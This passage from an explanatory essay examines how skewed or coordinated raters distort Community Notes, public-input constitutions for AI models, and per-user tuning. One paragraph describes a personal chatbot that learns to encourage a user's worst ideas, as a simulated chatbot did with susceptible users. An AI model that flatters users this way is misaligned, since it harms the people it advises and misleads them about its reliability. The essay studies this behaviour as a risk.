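The simulated attacks on Community Notes, in which a minority blocked helpful notes, resemble a real case. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes an account that posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. A note refuting the claim gained "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. This might have happened without the appeal, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

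Highly active raters also have a lot of influence, even without an organised campaign. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of contributors gives a disproportionate share of the ratings and is more politically polarised than contributors as a whole. It also found that rerunning the algorithm with different pools of raters changed which notes appeared.

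The rules favour frequent raters. X's algorithm excludes anyone who has rated fewer than ten notes, because it needs a rating history to work out a person's viewpoint. About 29% of the 1.1 million people who had joined by March 2025 fell below that minimum. Meta's *Community Notes* page also lists a minimum of ten ratings. Preventing capture would take the opposite kind of limit, a cap on frequent raters' influence, but bridging can't easily work without these minimums.

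The original algorithm also filtered out unreliable raters. It ran once to produce provisional results, then dropped people who had agreed with those results less than 66% of the time, along with some authors of poorly rated notes. Together these filters removed about half of the remaining raters.

From September 2022, agreement with the outcome also affected whether contributors could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that people in the minority camp then began to rate more like the majority. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

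That could mean people were becoming fairer, as the designers wanted, or that they were guessing what the majority would say, as the researchers suspect. The new rule might have changed people's behaviour, but so might Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter that October. Still, people do have an incentive to conform, which is especially awkward in a system that depends on them disagreeing honestly.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable after accounting for their leniency and viewpoint. Someone who reliably disagrees with the majority keeps their influence. On past Community Notes data, this method predicted unseen ratings better than X's algorithm did. However, a coordinated group of raters is also predictable, so the method would need testing against deliberate manipulation.

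### Recruited panels

Anthropic's constitutional AI trains a model on a written list of principles, which reduces the need for people to judge each answer. Anthropic has tried inviting the public to write these principles, an experiment reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). According to *C3AI* (2025), people submitted guidelines and voted on them. The team then used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result.

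According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public's model performed as well as or better than the one trained on Anthropic's own principles, so public input doesn't seem to have reduced quality much. A written list of principles is also easier to debate than thousands of clicks, because anyone can read it and object to a particular line.

But a panel doesn't settle what to do when its members disagree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that principles backed by most participants govern everyone, which is a kind of majority rule. If a perfectly representative panel of the image generator's users voted on a house style, it would choose plain images and leave 44% of users with a style they didn't want.

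The company also keeps a good deal of control. Four of the researchers turned the public's statements into the final principles, and their choice of words could have changed what the model learned. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Without such a study, participants can't know whether the rule they voted for made a difference.

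In 2025, OpenAI sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Public comments can reveal objections to a written policy, but the company decides what to change. Meta's Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, can be used directly in tuning, though someone still has to decide how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

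Recruiting raters reduces self-selection but doesn't eliminate it, as was the case with PRISM. People who agree to spend an hour on a chatbot's principles are probably more interested in chatbots than average. A panel that matches the census can also be wrong for the product. For example, a company that makes software for nurses should recruit nurses rather than a sample of the general public.

### A model for each user

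With personal tuning, nobody has to decide how to average people's preferences. The 440 people who prefer ornate images could get them and the other 560 could get plain ones, regardless of who rated most often.

Giving each user a separate model does not remove intensification, because repeated selection amplifies one person's preference just as it amplifies a group's. A user might want ornate pictures for posters and plain ones for diagrams, and pick the ornate image from 61% of mixed pairs. If her own model were retrained ten times on her picks from two images at a time, 91% of its output would be ornate. She would lose most of the plain images she wanted, even though no other user's votes had affected the model.

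A developer can prevent much of this narrowing by having a user rate images that her profile didn't influence, and by learning which style she wants for which kind of request. Midjourney also lets users reduce the strength of a profile, which helps if they notice the narrowing.

A personal model that gives advice is riskier than one that makes pictures. A chatbot that learns what one person approves of can learn to encourage that person's worst ideas, as the chatbot in the earlier simulation did with the susceptible 2% of its users. Personal models normally work by this kind of targeting. Most people would also be poor judges of a chatbot that had learned to agree with them.

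### What the repairs cost and where they have worked

| Remedy | What it costs | Strongest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | A small random sample, and noisier estimates | Schnabel and colleagues: real ratings of songs and coats |
| Bayesian correction | Assumptions about who clicks | Morandi and Viswanathan: simulated clicks |
| Filter for careless raters | Some honest dissent | Cai and Li: simulated users |
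| Bridging | Delay, and no decision on many divisive questions | Wojcik and colleagues: live experiment on Twitter |
| Recruited panel | Pay, recruitment and staff time | Huang and colleagues: a model trained on public input |
| Personal tuning | Many ratings from each user | Public use at Midjourney, with mostly anecdotal evidence |

Only bridging has been tested in a live experiment, and that experiment selected notes for tweets rather than tuning a model. Midjourney's personal profiles are a tuning method already in use, but users' anecdotes don't show how well they work for people in general. Weighting and filtering have been tested on songs or simulated users, but not on a chatbot with millions of customers.

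Developers have enough computing power, since the Bayesian correction ran in about 35 seconds on an Apple computer, but they lack information about people who don't rate. A modest amount of that information can be cheap. At the rate PRISM paid, one answer from each of 100 silent users would cost about £23. Finding them and persuading them to answer would cost more, but a company with subscribers already has their contact details.

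Midjourney could take some of the free hours it now gives its busiest raters and offer them to randomly chosen subscribers in exchange for their answers.
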